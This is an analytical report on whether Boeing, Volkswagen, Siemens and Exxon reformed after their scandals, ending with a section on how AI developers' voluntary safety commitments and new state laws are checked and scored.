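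Boeing reached another settlement, this time with the FAA, in May 2021. According to the FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021), Boeing had installed equipment with unapproved sensors on 759 aircraft. It had also submitted for certification about 178 MAX aircraft that may have had faulty slat tracks, the rails that guide movable panels on the front of the wing. The FAA required Boeing to analyse whether it was ready to build 737s faster without compromising safety.

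### What Boeing hid from the FAA

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose pitch up in one kind of sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the tail.

Two groups at the FAA reviewed the 737 MAX. One judged whether it was airworthy, and the other decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted training that pilots could finish in a few hours on a tablet, because requiring simulator sessions would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines. Prosecutors said Boeing saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training.

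Boeing admitted the following events in the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). In 2015 it told the training group that MCAS could work only in those high-speed turns. It then extended the software to nearly the whole speed range, including take-off and landing speeds, and told the airworthiness group but not the training group. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX saw MCAS working at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two men then deliberately kept the change from the training group.

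A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading set off MCAS, which repeatedly forced the plane's nose down. An appeals court ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026), attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

### An agreement without a monitor

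Prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred the case for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which equaled Boeing's estimated savings and was the lowest amount in the guideline range.

The agreement let Boeing report on its own progress instead of requiring an independent monitor. Prosecutors reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that other Boeing staff had told the FAA's airworthiness group the truth. They also gave Boeing credit for creating a board committee on aerospace safety, making all its engineers report to the chief engineer, and replacing much of its top leadership.

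Columbia law professor John Coffee called the finding on how far the misconduct had spread "without precedent" in an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Columbia Law Professor John Coffee Says Boeing Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. He argued that prosecutors could not know how far it had spread, because neither they nor an independent law firm had investigated.

The finding matters to a forecaster because the case reveals much more about the rest of Boeing if the company's culture encouraged the two pilots' conduct than if they alone were responsible. A jury later acquitted a technical pilot whose main defence was that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's culture, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The acquittal doesn't prove that his account of the culture was right.

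### Four missing bolts

Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 had just left Portland, Oregon, when it lost its left door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards. The plug had moved by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free.

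In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug to give access to damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection once the plug was closed, but nobody created one. The door worker who normally did the job was on leave, and none of the door team on duty that morning had ever opened a plug. Someone closed the plug during a later shift, when no door workers were on duty, and insulation hid the empty bolt holes. Investigators never learned who opened or closed it.

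The removal procedure had caused trouble for at least ten years. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and it came up in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023, nine of which Boeing reported itself. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions, but workers kept removing parts without recording the removals. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, except that Boeing's workers were breaking a written rule.

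Boeing had also hired people with no manufacturing experience when it tried to raise production in 2022, without assessing the risk. The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed.

Investigators could not reach a conclusion about Boeing's safety culture. Some production workers told the NTSB that they were comfortable raising concerns, while others feared reprisals. Most of those who mentioned pressure to meet deadlines did not consider it excessive. The NTSB planned a wider survey for October 2024, but a seven-week strike stopped production, and the agency decided that later answers would not reflect conditions in 2023.

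In February 2024, an expert panel set up under a 2020 law reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. The people it interviewed doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. But the panel concentrated on the unit that does delegated work for the FAA, so its findings are only indirect evidence about the Renton production line.

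### The breach finding

The Justice Department had six months after the agreement's term ended to decide whether Boeing had complied. On 14 May 2024 it told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme.

The department's reasoning connected fraud with factory work through paperwork. Before Boeing delivers a MAX to an American customer, an employee certifies to the FAA that the aircraft matches its approved design, relying on records from the factory. If those records are wrong, the certificate may be false. The department found that Boeing had not extended its anti-fraud controls far enough into manufacturing, and gave three main examples:

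- Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 identified work done out of sequence as a risk, but senior executives put moving aircraft through the factory ahead of reducing it.
- Boeing received many reports of workers removing parts without the required records.
- Workers at the 787 factory in South Carolina had stamped jobs as complete when they were not, which Boeing disclosed to prosecutors in April 2024.

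None of these is a finding that Boeing had committed another fraud. The department said that the workers who made the false stamps did not understand the policy and had not received effective training. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) contrasted the case with that of Ericsson, which had withheld evidence from prosecutors. Boeing's alleged breach was a failure to build good enough controls, which is harder to judge than withholding evidence.

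Boeing did not accept the finding. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024), the judge wrote that Boeing "hints that it may have legitimate arguments" against it. The 2025 agreement also states that the account of the breach expresses the department's views, not Boeing's. No court ruled on whether Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, because the agreement left that decision to prosecutors alone.

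### A guilty plea that never happened

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. The Department of Justice told the court that the deal included three years of probation with an independent monitor. The deal also required Boeing to spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. He objected to a clause on diversity in choosing the monitor because he thought it would lead the government to consider race. He also objected that the court would have no say in the choice and that Boeing could ignore the monitor's fraud-prevention advice without breaching its probation. He wrote that the government had overseen Boeing for three years and that, if Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement, this oversight had failed.

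The department then agreed to drop the charge under a non-prosecution agreement signed on 29 May 2025, so Boeing would avoid a conviction. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty, which brought the total penalty to the legal maximum, and $444.5 million more to the families. The $455 million spending requirement remained, but a compliance consultant chosen by Boeing replaced the monitor. The agreement lasts two years from its signing or the consultant's hiring, whichever came later, so its full term cannot finish before the end of May 2027.

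O'Connor approved the dismissal on 6 November 2025, though he disagreed with it. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, and he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession. But under precedent, he could not refuse the dismissal merely because he thought prosecutors had misjudged the public interest.

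The families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can still bring back the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

Civil cases have continued separately. In July 2026, an appeals court stopped investors from suing as a group over Boeing's statements about safety before the blowout, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The following month, a Delaware judge dismissed a suit that blamed directors and officers for the problems behind the blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed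 in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) describes Boeing accepting full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian Airlines crash. These cases decide who can sue and who must pay, so they are weak evidence of whether Boeing now builds safer aircraft.

### Did one kind of failure foretell another?

| Kind of failure | On the public record by mid-2021 | Reported in 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a regulator | Two pilots hid the change to MCAS | False stamps on 787s, by workers who misunderstood the rules |
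| Factory quality | Misshapen fasteners, unapproved sensors, suspect slat tracks | Missing bolts, parts removed without records |
| Safety culture | Alleged pressure on staff doing FAA work | Doubts in the same unit about protection from retaliation |

Boeing's past problems continued most clearly in factory quality. It had settled with the FAA twice over production faults, and the door plug was another, on the same model as the slat tracks. Its problems also continued to some extent in safety culture, since the pressure cases and the expert panel's doubts both concerned staff who do work the FAA delegates to Boeing.

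The criminal case was much less relevant to the blowout. The pilots who hid the change to MCAS worked in a different part of Boeing from the people who opened the door plug. The pilots acted deliberately to protect a sales advantage, whereas the NTSB attributed the missing bolts to human error in a badly designed system. There is also no finding that Boeing deceived the FAA again on the same scale. This fits the wider research, in which past violations predict similar violations better than they predict misconduct elsewhere in a company.

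A common cause is still possible. If the Justice Department's account is right, Boeing put commercial goals ahead of caution both when it wanted to avoid simulator training and when its executives were reluctant to slow the factory. But almost every manufacturer faces pressure over cost and delivery. To show that Boeing handled that pressure worse, investigators would need comparable evidence from its competitors, and none of the official reports on the blowout includes that comparison.

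### Production under new management

Kelly Ortberg took over as chief executive in August 2024. The FAA had capped 737 production at 38 aircraft a month after the blowout, and in October 2025 it let Boeing build 42. The increase suggests that the regulator was more satisfied with the factory, but it does not measure how many faults remain in the finished aircraft.

Boeing chose six measures of production health after the FAA ordered a recovery plan. They include workers' proficiency, faulty products that get past inspection, shortages from suppliers, hours of rework per aircraft and jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. These are sensible measures, because rework and unfinished jobs created the conditions for the missing bolts.

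Boeing's figures for rework and unfinished work may also miss jobs in which a worker removes a part without recording it. Its measures could therefore improve while the fault that caused the blowout continued, much as BP's injury rates improved while its refineries remained dangerous. Random physical checks of finished aircraft against their removal records would test for this fault more directly.

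A year or two without another blowout would also be weak evidence, because accidents this serious are rare even when a factory is badly run.

Boeing is also redesigning the door plug. The new design adds devices that would hold the plug in place without its bolts and would stop workers from fitting the cabin wall until the devices were engaged. In May 2025, Boeing expected to begin installing it on new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it. The redesign would protect passengers from the same mistake even if factory practices never changed, but it would not address other parts that workers remove without recording it.

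In 2021, prosecutors praised Boeing's reforms and its new leaders, but three years later they found that the reforms had not reached far enough into the factory. In 2025, they said Boeing had made "meaningful improvements" to its compliance programme, and they relied on the FAA to keep up its closer oversight. Their more recent praise should carry less weight, though the FAA is now watching the production lines much more closely.

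### Forecast or hindsight?

The strongest argument that Boeing's record predicted the blowout starts with its FAA settlements. By May 2021 it was public knowledge that Boeing had failed to meet a five-year commitment to improve and was still presenting aircraft with suspect parts for certification. The FAA had also asked whether Boeing was ready to build 737s faster. The following year Boeing tried to do so with inexperienced workers. The NTSB found that Boeing's readiness reviews covered matters such as supplies and available staff, but did not fully consider hazards that could lead to an accident. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the failings "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

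But outsiders knew less than either of them, because the long history of trouble with the removal procedure was in internal audits, staff reports and regulatory files. Even the FAA's inspectors, who recorded 68 alleged breaches at Renton in the year to September 2023, did not mention that procedure in any of them. Boeing also delivers hundreds of aircraft a year, so sixteen compliance issues in six years look less alarming before an accident than after one. The NTSB argued that there had been warnings, citing an old theory that many minor incidents precede each serious accident. Even if that is true, most minor incidents are not followed by a serious accident, so nobody can tell from them which procedure will cause the next one.

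The breach finding can't settle the argument, because it may not be independent of the blowout. A lawyer for the victims' families told the court that the government "was forced" to find a breach after the door plug came off. Whether or not that is true, the agreement's term had less than two days left when the accident happened. If the bolts had been in place, prosecutors might well have dropped the charge in 2024, and Boeing would have counted as a company that kept its agreement. Treating the blowout and the breach as separate relapses may therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

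In mid-2021, a careful forecaster should have expected more production faults on the 737, and more trouble if Boeing built it faster. The FAA's three settlements, which together cost Boeing less than $40 million, were a stronger reason to expect this than the criminal case, which cost it $2.5 billion. Nothing on the public record suggested that a door plug would fail, or that a serious accident within three years was more likely than not.

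## Did Volkswagen, Siemens and Exxon change after their scandals?

Prosecutors praised Boeing's reforms in 2021 but found them inadequate three years later. Volkswagen, Siemens and Exxon have had longer to show results. Volkswagen's diesel scandal broke 11 years ago, Siemens pleaded guilty in a bribery case 18 years ago, and the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska 37 years ago. All three companies have been in trouble again, although outsiders have praised them for changing.

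### Volkswagen's two defeat devices

A defeat device switches off or weakens a car's pollution controls in normal driving. Volkswagen has settled American cases over two kinds of defeat device. In July 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused it of using switches that cut out pollution controls at low temperatures, according to The Independent. The EPA suspected that 25,000 vehicles had them. Volkswagen acknowledged the switches but admitted no wrongdoing, and in March 1974 it paid $120,000, about $5 per vehicle. Gardella and Brunker, citing a newspaper report from the time, write that the EPA accused the company of not telling regulators about the switches.

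The later device was software in diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. It was in about 590,000 American vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA exposed the fraud in September 2015. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Its fines and settlements had passed $33 billion by September 2020, according to the Associated Press (2020).

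Volkswagen's two settlements were more than 40 years apart. Connor ignored how long ago the earlier offence took place when counting cartels, and by that rule Volkswagen is a repeat offender. The offences were slightly closer together, because engineers began designing the diesel software in about 2006. But a manager who was 35 in 1973 would have been 68 by then, so hardly anyone responsible for the switches can have worked on the software.

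Over such a long period, a second offence is also likely by chance. If every carmaker had a 2% chance each year of a new emissions case, 55% would have at least one within 40 years. Other manufacturers had cases too. General Motors agreed to pay $45 million in 1995 after the US government accused it of circumventing pollution controls, and several makers of diesel truck engines reached a $1 billion settlement in 1998. The 1974 case therefore did little to distinguish Volkswagen from other companies that could profit from weakening pollution controls.

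Volkswagen also had a smaller case in between, which Center for Auto Safety's *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules* dates to June 2005. The company paid $1.1 million for failing to promptly report and correct faulty oxygen sensors in at least 326,000 cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which called it the largest civil penalty for that type of violation. The 2005 case was a better warning than the 1974 settlement because it came about a year before work on the software began. But reporting a fault late is very different from designing software to deceive the regulator.

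### What Volkswagen's monitor certified

Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days of the scandal becoming public. His successor, Matthias Müller, came from inside the group, where he had run Porsche. American authorities required the company to accept an outside monitor. Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, began a three-year term in that role in June 2017, according to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*. He also audited the company's compliance with its settlements with the EPA and California.

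In October 2019 Volkswagen announced a 90-day extension of the monitorship, which gave it more time to test and adjust its new measures. It ended in September 2020. By then the company had a single code of conduct for all its businesses and a larger whistleblower system. Volkswagen said that Thompson's final audit had found no new violations of the settlements it covered.

Thompson confirmed that Volkswagen had met its commitments under the plea agreement. But *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team*, published by his deputy's law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, notes that the monitorship excluded Porsche, although Porsche was a defendant in the EPA's civil case. Thompson therefore certified that most of the group had kept a set of promises to American authorities, not that Volkswagen had obeyed the law everywhere.

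In July 2021, ten months after the monitor left, the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million for colluding with BMW and Daimler. The three had agreed not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The collusion lasted from 2009 to 2014 and ended before the diesel scandal broke. The fine is therefore not evidence of how Volkswagen behaved after its reforms, though it would look like a quick relapse in a list of penalties arranged by date.

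A 2022 European court ruling is more relevant. After the scandal, Volkswagen updated the software in its European diesels to remove the cheating function, but with the update, one of the pollution controls worked fully only when the outside temperature was between 15°C and 33°C. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was also a defeat device, which European law permits only in narrow circumstances. Volkswagen argued that the setting protected the engine. Germany's regulator had approved the update and other carmakers used similar settings, so the ruling is poor evidence of a new fraud. It does suggest that Volkswagen still chose the interpretation of the rules that was easiest on its engines. The method also closely resembled the one it had used in 1973.

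### Siemens replaces its board

Until 1999 German law allowed companies to bribe foreign officials and deduct the bribes from their taxes. Siemens employees could withdraw up to a million euros at a time from cash desks in the company's offices. Siemens kept paying bribes after Germany banned foreign bribery, and after it listed its shares in New York in March 2001, which brought it under American bribery law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty* (2008), Siemens paid out about $1.36 billion through suspect channels between the listing and 2007, including $805.5 million intended at least partly as bribes.

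Munich prosecutors raided Siemens in November 2006. The company settled with German and American authorities for a total of $1.6 billion. It had begun most of its reforms before the final settlement in December 2008. Siemens (2008) reported that none of the 11 people on its managing board in April 2006 were still at the company. In 2007 it hired Peter Löscher, its first chief executive who had not worked at Siemens before.

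Siemens's compliance department changed even more. In 2006 the head office had a part-time chief compliance officer and five or six lawyers for a company of 475,000 people. About 75 other compliance officers reported to the managers they were supposed to check. Two years later Siemens had more than 500 full-time compliance staff, who reported to the chief compliance officer. It also reduced the number of its bank accounts, registered them centrally and required checks on every outside business partner.

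Siemens spent €553 million on outside lawyers and accountants to investigate its past. It offered employees an amnesty, and more than 171 applied for it or for leniency. Some admitted lying in earlier interviews. The company had a strong reason to be thorough, since prosecutors recommended a much lower fine in return for its cooperation and reforms.

The plea agreement added a monitor, Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, for up to four years, according to A&O Shearman. He made 114 recommendations in his first report. In October 2011 he concluded that Siemens had fully implemented them, according to 100Reporters (2021), a news organisation that sued the Justice Department to obtain his reports.

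### Selling scanners to Chinese hospitals

Siemens sold medical equipment to Chinese state hospitals through independent resellers. A reseller can charge a hospital far more than it pays Siemens, then use part of the difference to bribe the official who chose the equipment, without the bribe appearing in Siemens' accounts.

Meng-Lin Liu, a former Siemens compliance officer in China, said that one of Waigel's recommendations was to review the checks on such resellers. Siemens did the review, and its reviewers noticed that some resellers had once been the purchasing departments of the hospitals they supplied, an obvious warning sign. But in June 2010 two senior compliance officers sent a memo that let three of the company's four types of reseller arrangement escape the stricter screening. They acknowledged in a footnote that a reseller and a hospital might make other deals "under the table".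 Waigel could accurately report that Siemens had carried out the recommendation, because he had asked only for a review.

Court records suggest that bribery involving Siemens products continued after the company's 2008 settlement. ICIJ's *German media reveals how Chinese bribes for Siemens products flowed* (2018) describes dozens of Chinese judgments involving distributors of Siemens medical equipment, most of them over events after the settlement. In one case that 100Reporters found, a Siemens manager offered a hospital president two million yuan (about $300,000) for help in winning bids, in the same year that Waigel finished his work as compliance monitor.

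Liu lost his job after raising concerns about resellers' prices, though Siemens says he left by mutual agreement. An American court dismissed his lawsuit because the whistleblower law did not apply abroad, without deciding whether his allegations were true. Siemens told 100Reporters that it stops dealing with distributors when it finds misconduct.

The McGraw Center's *Pandemic, Prosecutions Aside, Bribery Persists in Chinese Hospitals* calls this a relapse into tolerating corruption, which is a fair description of the 2010 memo. But it also suggests that resellers for General Electric and Philips submitted inflated bids, so Siemens may have been no worse than its competitors. The Chinese cases involve distributors and local sales staff, whereas before 2007 members of some divisions' boards had taken part in the bribery. The reforms seem to have shut down the old slush funds but not stopped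 the bribes that other companies paid to sell Siemens' products.

A later crime involved more senior people. In 2019 an employee of Dominion Energy, an American utility, gave Siemens the confidential bids of two competitors for a power plant contract. Siemens lowered its bid and won. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Energy, Inc. pleads guilty to stealing confidential competitor information* states that the head of North American sales passed the information to other senior executives and to representatives of the German parent company, and that representatives of the parent were among those who approved the lower bid. Siemens later spun off its energy business, including the American subsidiary, which agreed in 2024 to pay $104 million and serve three years' probation.

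Managers again broke the law to win a large contract, though this was not a bribery case. The company told BNN Bloomberg that it discovered the conduct in 2020 and informed its customer and the two competitors (*Siemens Energy to Pay $104 Million in DOJ Trade Secret Probe*, 2024). If so, the controls failed to prevent the crime but helped uncover it within about a year.

### Exxon after the Valdez

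The Exxon Valdez struck a reef in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Explanations for the spill include a tired and overworked crew, too few escort vessels and the tanker's single hull. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and agreed to pay more than $1 billion to the US and Alaskan governments. Congress passed stricter rules for tankers in 1990. In 1992 Exxon introduced the Operations Integrity Management System, which has 11 requirements covering areas including risk assessment, training, maintenance and accident investigations. The company designed the system itself, and no outside monitor supervised it.

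The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster held up Exxon's response as an example to other oil companies. In *Changing Business as Usual*, it called the reported improvements in Exxon's safety and environmental performance impressive. Exxon supplied the evidence: a top score from a corporate governance rating firm, no spills from ships between 2006 and 2009, and a record low rate of injuries that kept people off work. But a low injury rate is no better evidence for Exxon than it was for BP, which the commission criticised for concentrating on injuries.

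Government data support the praise more strongly. The commission listed 79 occasions between 1996 and 2009 when companies lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. Five are under BP's name and none under Exxon's, although one entry names no company. The list doesn't show how many wells each company drilled, and BP had become the leading operator there. On land, the Center for Public Integrity counted the most flagrant violations at American refineries and attributed 760 to BP and one to Exxon. These figures suggest that Exxon was safer than BP, but they don't show whether Exxon's system was the reason or whether Exxon was already safer before 1989.

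### Two explosions under the new system

Two accidents show how the system worked in practice. On 25 September 1998 an explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two employees of Exxon's subsidiary Esso and injured eight. A flow of warm oil had stopped, and part of the plant had become so cold that its steel turned brittle. When workers restarted the flow, a heat exchanger broke open. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses.

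Six months earlier, an assessment team had concluded that Esso was applying Exxon's management system successfully, but a Royal Commission found otherwise. Esso had budgeted every year since 1995 for a detailed hazard study of the plant but never carried it out, and the operating manual had no instructions for what to do if the oil stopped flowing. The commission thought that running the system had become separate from the work at the plant.

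Exxon's own investigators partly disagreed, saying that training and procedures at Longford were effective overall, but they accepted that the missing study would probably have identified the hazard, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon*. In 2001 a jury convicted Esso of 11 workplace safety offences, and a court fined it A$2 million, according to BTW Media.

The second explosion happened on 18 February 2015 at Exxon's refinery in Torrance, California. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) traces it to a repair. A machine in the unit that makes petrol had stopped, and managers wanted workers to open it while the rest of the unit stood idle. Exxon's rules normally required a solid metal plate to seal off the pipe leading to the machine. The managers reused an exemption from this rule that engineers had written for a similar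 repair in 2012.

In 2012 steam pressure and a layer of powder on top of a closed valve kept flammable vapour away from the machine. The written exemption did not mention the powder, and it set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour when the actual flow had been about 7,000. By 2015 six years of erosion had probably damaged the valve, so it could no longer hold the powder. After operators reduced the steam, vapour flowed backwards through the unit into a pollution filter that produces sparks.

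Four contractors needed first aid. A large piece of debris landed close to tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which can kill at 30 parts per million. A manager had taken the exemption to five colleagues one at a time for approval, and none of them considered whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012. Exxon refused to give the Board information about how it would have prevented or contained an acid release, and the Board went to court to get the information.

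Exxon's system required risk assessments, but managers at both sites operated without the most important one. At Torrance they also treated an earlier success as proof of safety, as NASA had with its O-rings. The refinery had belonged to Mobil until the 1999 merger, but Exxon had 15 years after that to introduce its own methods. The Valdez reforms may well have made Exxon's ships safer, but they were a poor reason to assume that an ageing gas plant or refinery was safe.

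The Torrance refinery continued to have accidents after the explosion. The Los Angeles Times (2017) listed an acid leak in September 2015, while Exxon still ran the refinery, and three fires after the American company PBF took over in July 2016. Many employees stayed on under PBF, and some of the risk probably came from the site itself, as at BP's former refinery in Toledo. In 2021 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted Exxon's response to one of its recommendations (*Status Change Summary*, 2021).

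### Which conditions favoured reform?

| | Volkswagen | Siemens | Exxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of leaders | Chief executive replaced by an insider | Whole managing board replaced, with an outsider in charge | Chief executive stayed until he retired in 1993 |
| Approximate cost | Over $33 billion | $1.6 billion in penalties and €553 million for investigators | $4 billion, including clean-up and private damages |
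| Cost as a share of one year's revenue | 14% | 2% | 4% to 5% |
| Outside monitor | Three years and three months | Up to four years | None |
| Did the old conduct still pay? | Hardly in the US, more so in Europe | Yes, where officials expected bribes | No for careless shipping, sometimes for delaying a shutdown |

The size of the penalty doesn't explain the results well. Siemens paid the smallest share of its revenue and made the most thorough changes to its leadership. Exxon kept its chief executive and had no monitor, yet seems to have become much better at avoiding tanker spills. This is less surprising given the wider research, which found that monitors had no clear lasting effect and that hiring a new leader from inside or outside the company made no difference to antitrust offending.

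Incentives better explain how Volkswagen and Exxon behaved after their scandals. Volkswagen stopped selling diesel cars in the United States, so it no longer had a reason to cheat on American diesel tests. Its first large settlement there also included $4.7 billion to reduce pollution and support zero-emission vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). Exxon learned from the Valdez spill that one careless voyage could cost billions, and Congress then tightened the rules for every tanker owner.

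Problems recurred where the old conduct was still profitable. Siemens' staff had sales targets to meet in a market where many hospital officials took bribes. At Exxon's Torrance refinery, leaving the unit idle avoided a full shutdown. Exxon faced state penalties of only $566,600 for the explosion (Occupational Health & Safety, *CSB's Top Torrance Recommendation Concerns Variances*, 2017), but the long reduction in output cost California's drivers an estimated $2.4 billion in higher petrol prices (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *CSB Releases Final Report into 2015 Explosion at ExxonMobil Refinery in Torrance*, 2017).

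With only three companies, it is easy to find a pattern like this after the fact. These three are also well known because they survived enormous scandals, so they can't show how often companies reform. All three got into trouble again, but that means little, since Burns and colleagues found that all 50 of the large American companies they studied reoffended within five years. The cases do disprove some sweeping claims. Siemens shows that replacing a whole managing board and hiring hundreds of compliance staff is not enough to end misconduct everywhere in a company. It also shows that a company can dismantle a system of bribery that generations of its managers had passed down.

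### Reform or better concealment?

A sceptic would say that a punished company learns mainly how to avoid being caught, and Siemens' history before 2006 supports this view. As the rules became stricter, its managers moved from cash to false consulting contracts. When the company restricted consulting contracts in 2005, some managers renamed them "agency agreements". Others signed payment approvals on sticky notes that they could remove if anyone investigated. Counting Siemens' new policies between 1999 and 2006 would therefore have given a misleading impression of steady progress.

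A company's record alone doesn't show whether the company has reformed or become better at hiding misconduct. Suppose a company pays 20 bribes a year and outsiders discover one in ten, which adds two cases a year to its record. The record will show one case a year if the company halves its bribery, or if it still pays 20 bribes but hides them so well that outsiders discover only one in twenty. Reform can also make a record look worse for a time. In 2013 Siemens reported its own part in a Brazilian cartel of train suppliers, which a less honest company might have kept quiet.

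The best way to judge whether a company has reformed is to look for evidence it doesn't control. Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's diesel fraud by measuring exhaust on the road instead of in a laboratory, and the EU has since added road tests to its approval of new cars, which would make the same fraud much harder to hide. At Siemens, an auditor could compare what hospitals paid for scanners with what the company received, as Liu did. At a refinery, inspectors can check whether a valve still holds. The evidence of reform is therefore strongest for Volkswagen's exhaust emissions, which outsiders can measure, and weakest for Siemens' sales through resellers, where any bribe would be in someone else's accounts.

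## Have AI developers kept their safety commitments?

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise about testing, security, disclosure or limits on its models. The leading developers have made such promises to governments since July 2023, and California began enforcing some of them by law in January 2026. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's diesel fraud by measuring exhaust on the road, but outsiders can seldom measure what an AI developer does before it releases a model. Most attempts to check these promises therefore rely on what companies publish about themselves.

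### Promises and laws

In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders try to make their models misbehave, to share information about dangers, and to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The White House set no penalties and created no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

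At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own rules for deciding which tests and safeguards a model needs. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep severe risks below a level set in its framework.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too. But companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law.

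California's SB 53 makes companies' own frameworks legally binding. It covers developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Brookings adds that before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on it that includes the results of their tests for catastrophic risks.

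New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Commitment or law | Type | Status in December 2026 |
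|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Promise | Never withdrawn, no penalties |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Promise | Deadline for frameworks passed in February 2025 |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Promise, but binding on large developers in California | In use, and often revised |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with a law | In use; the AI Act allows fines from August 2026 |
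| California's SB 53 | Law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A draft federal bill would override the state laws and give the government power to stop the release of dangerous models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Scoring what companies publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the White House commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

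The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

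A company scored zero on a commitment if the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept it, so a zero does not show that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves. High scores could also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

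The study also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. All 16 companies published what their models could do, for example, but they had good commercial reasons to do that anyway.

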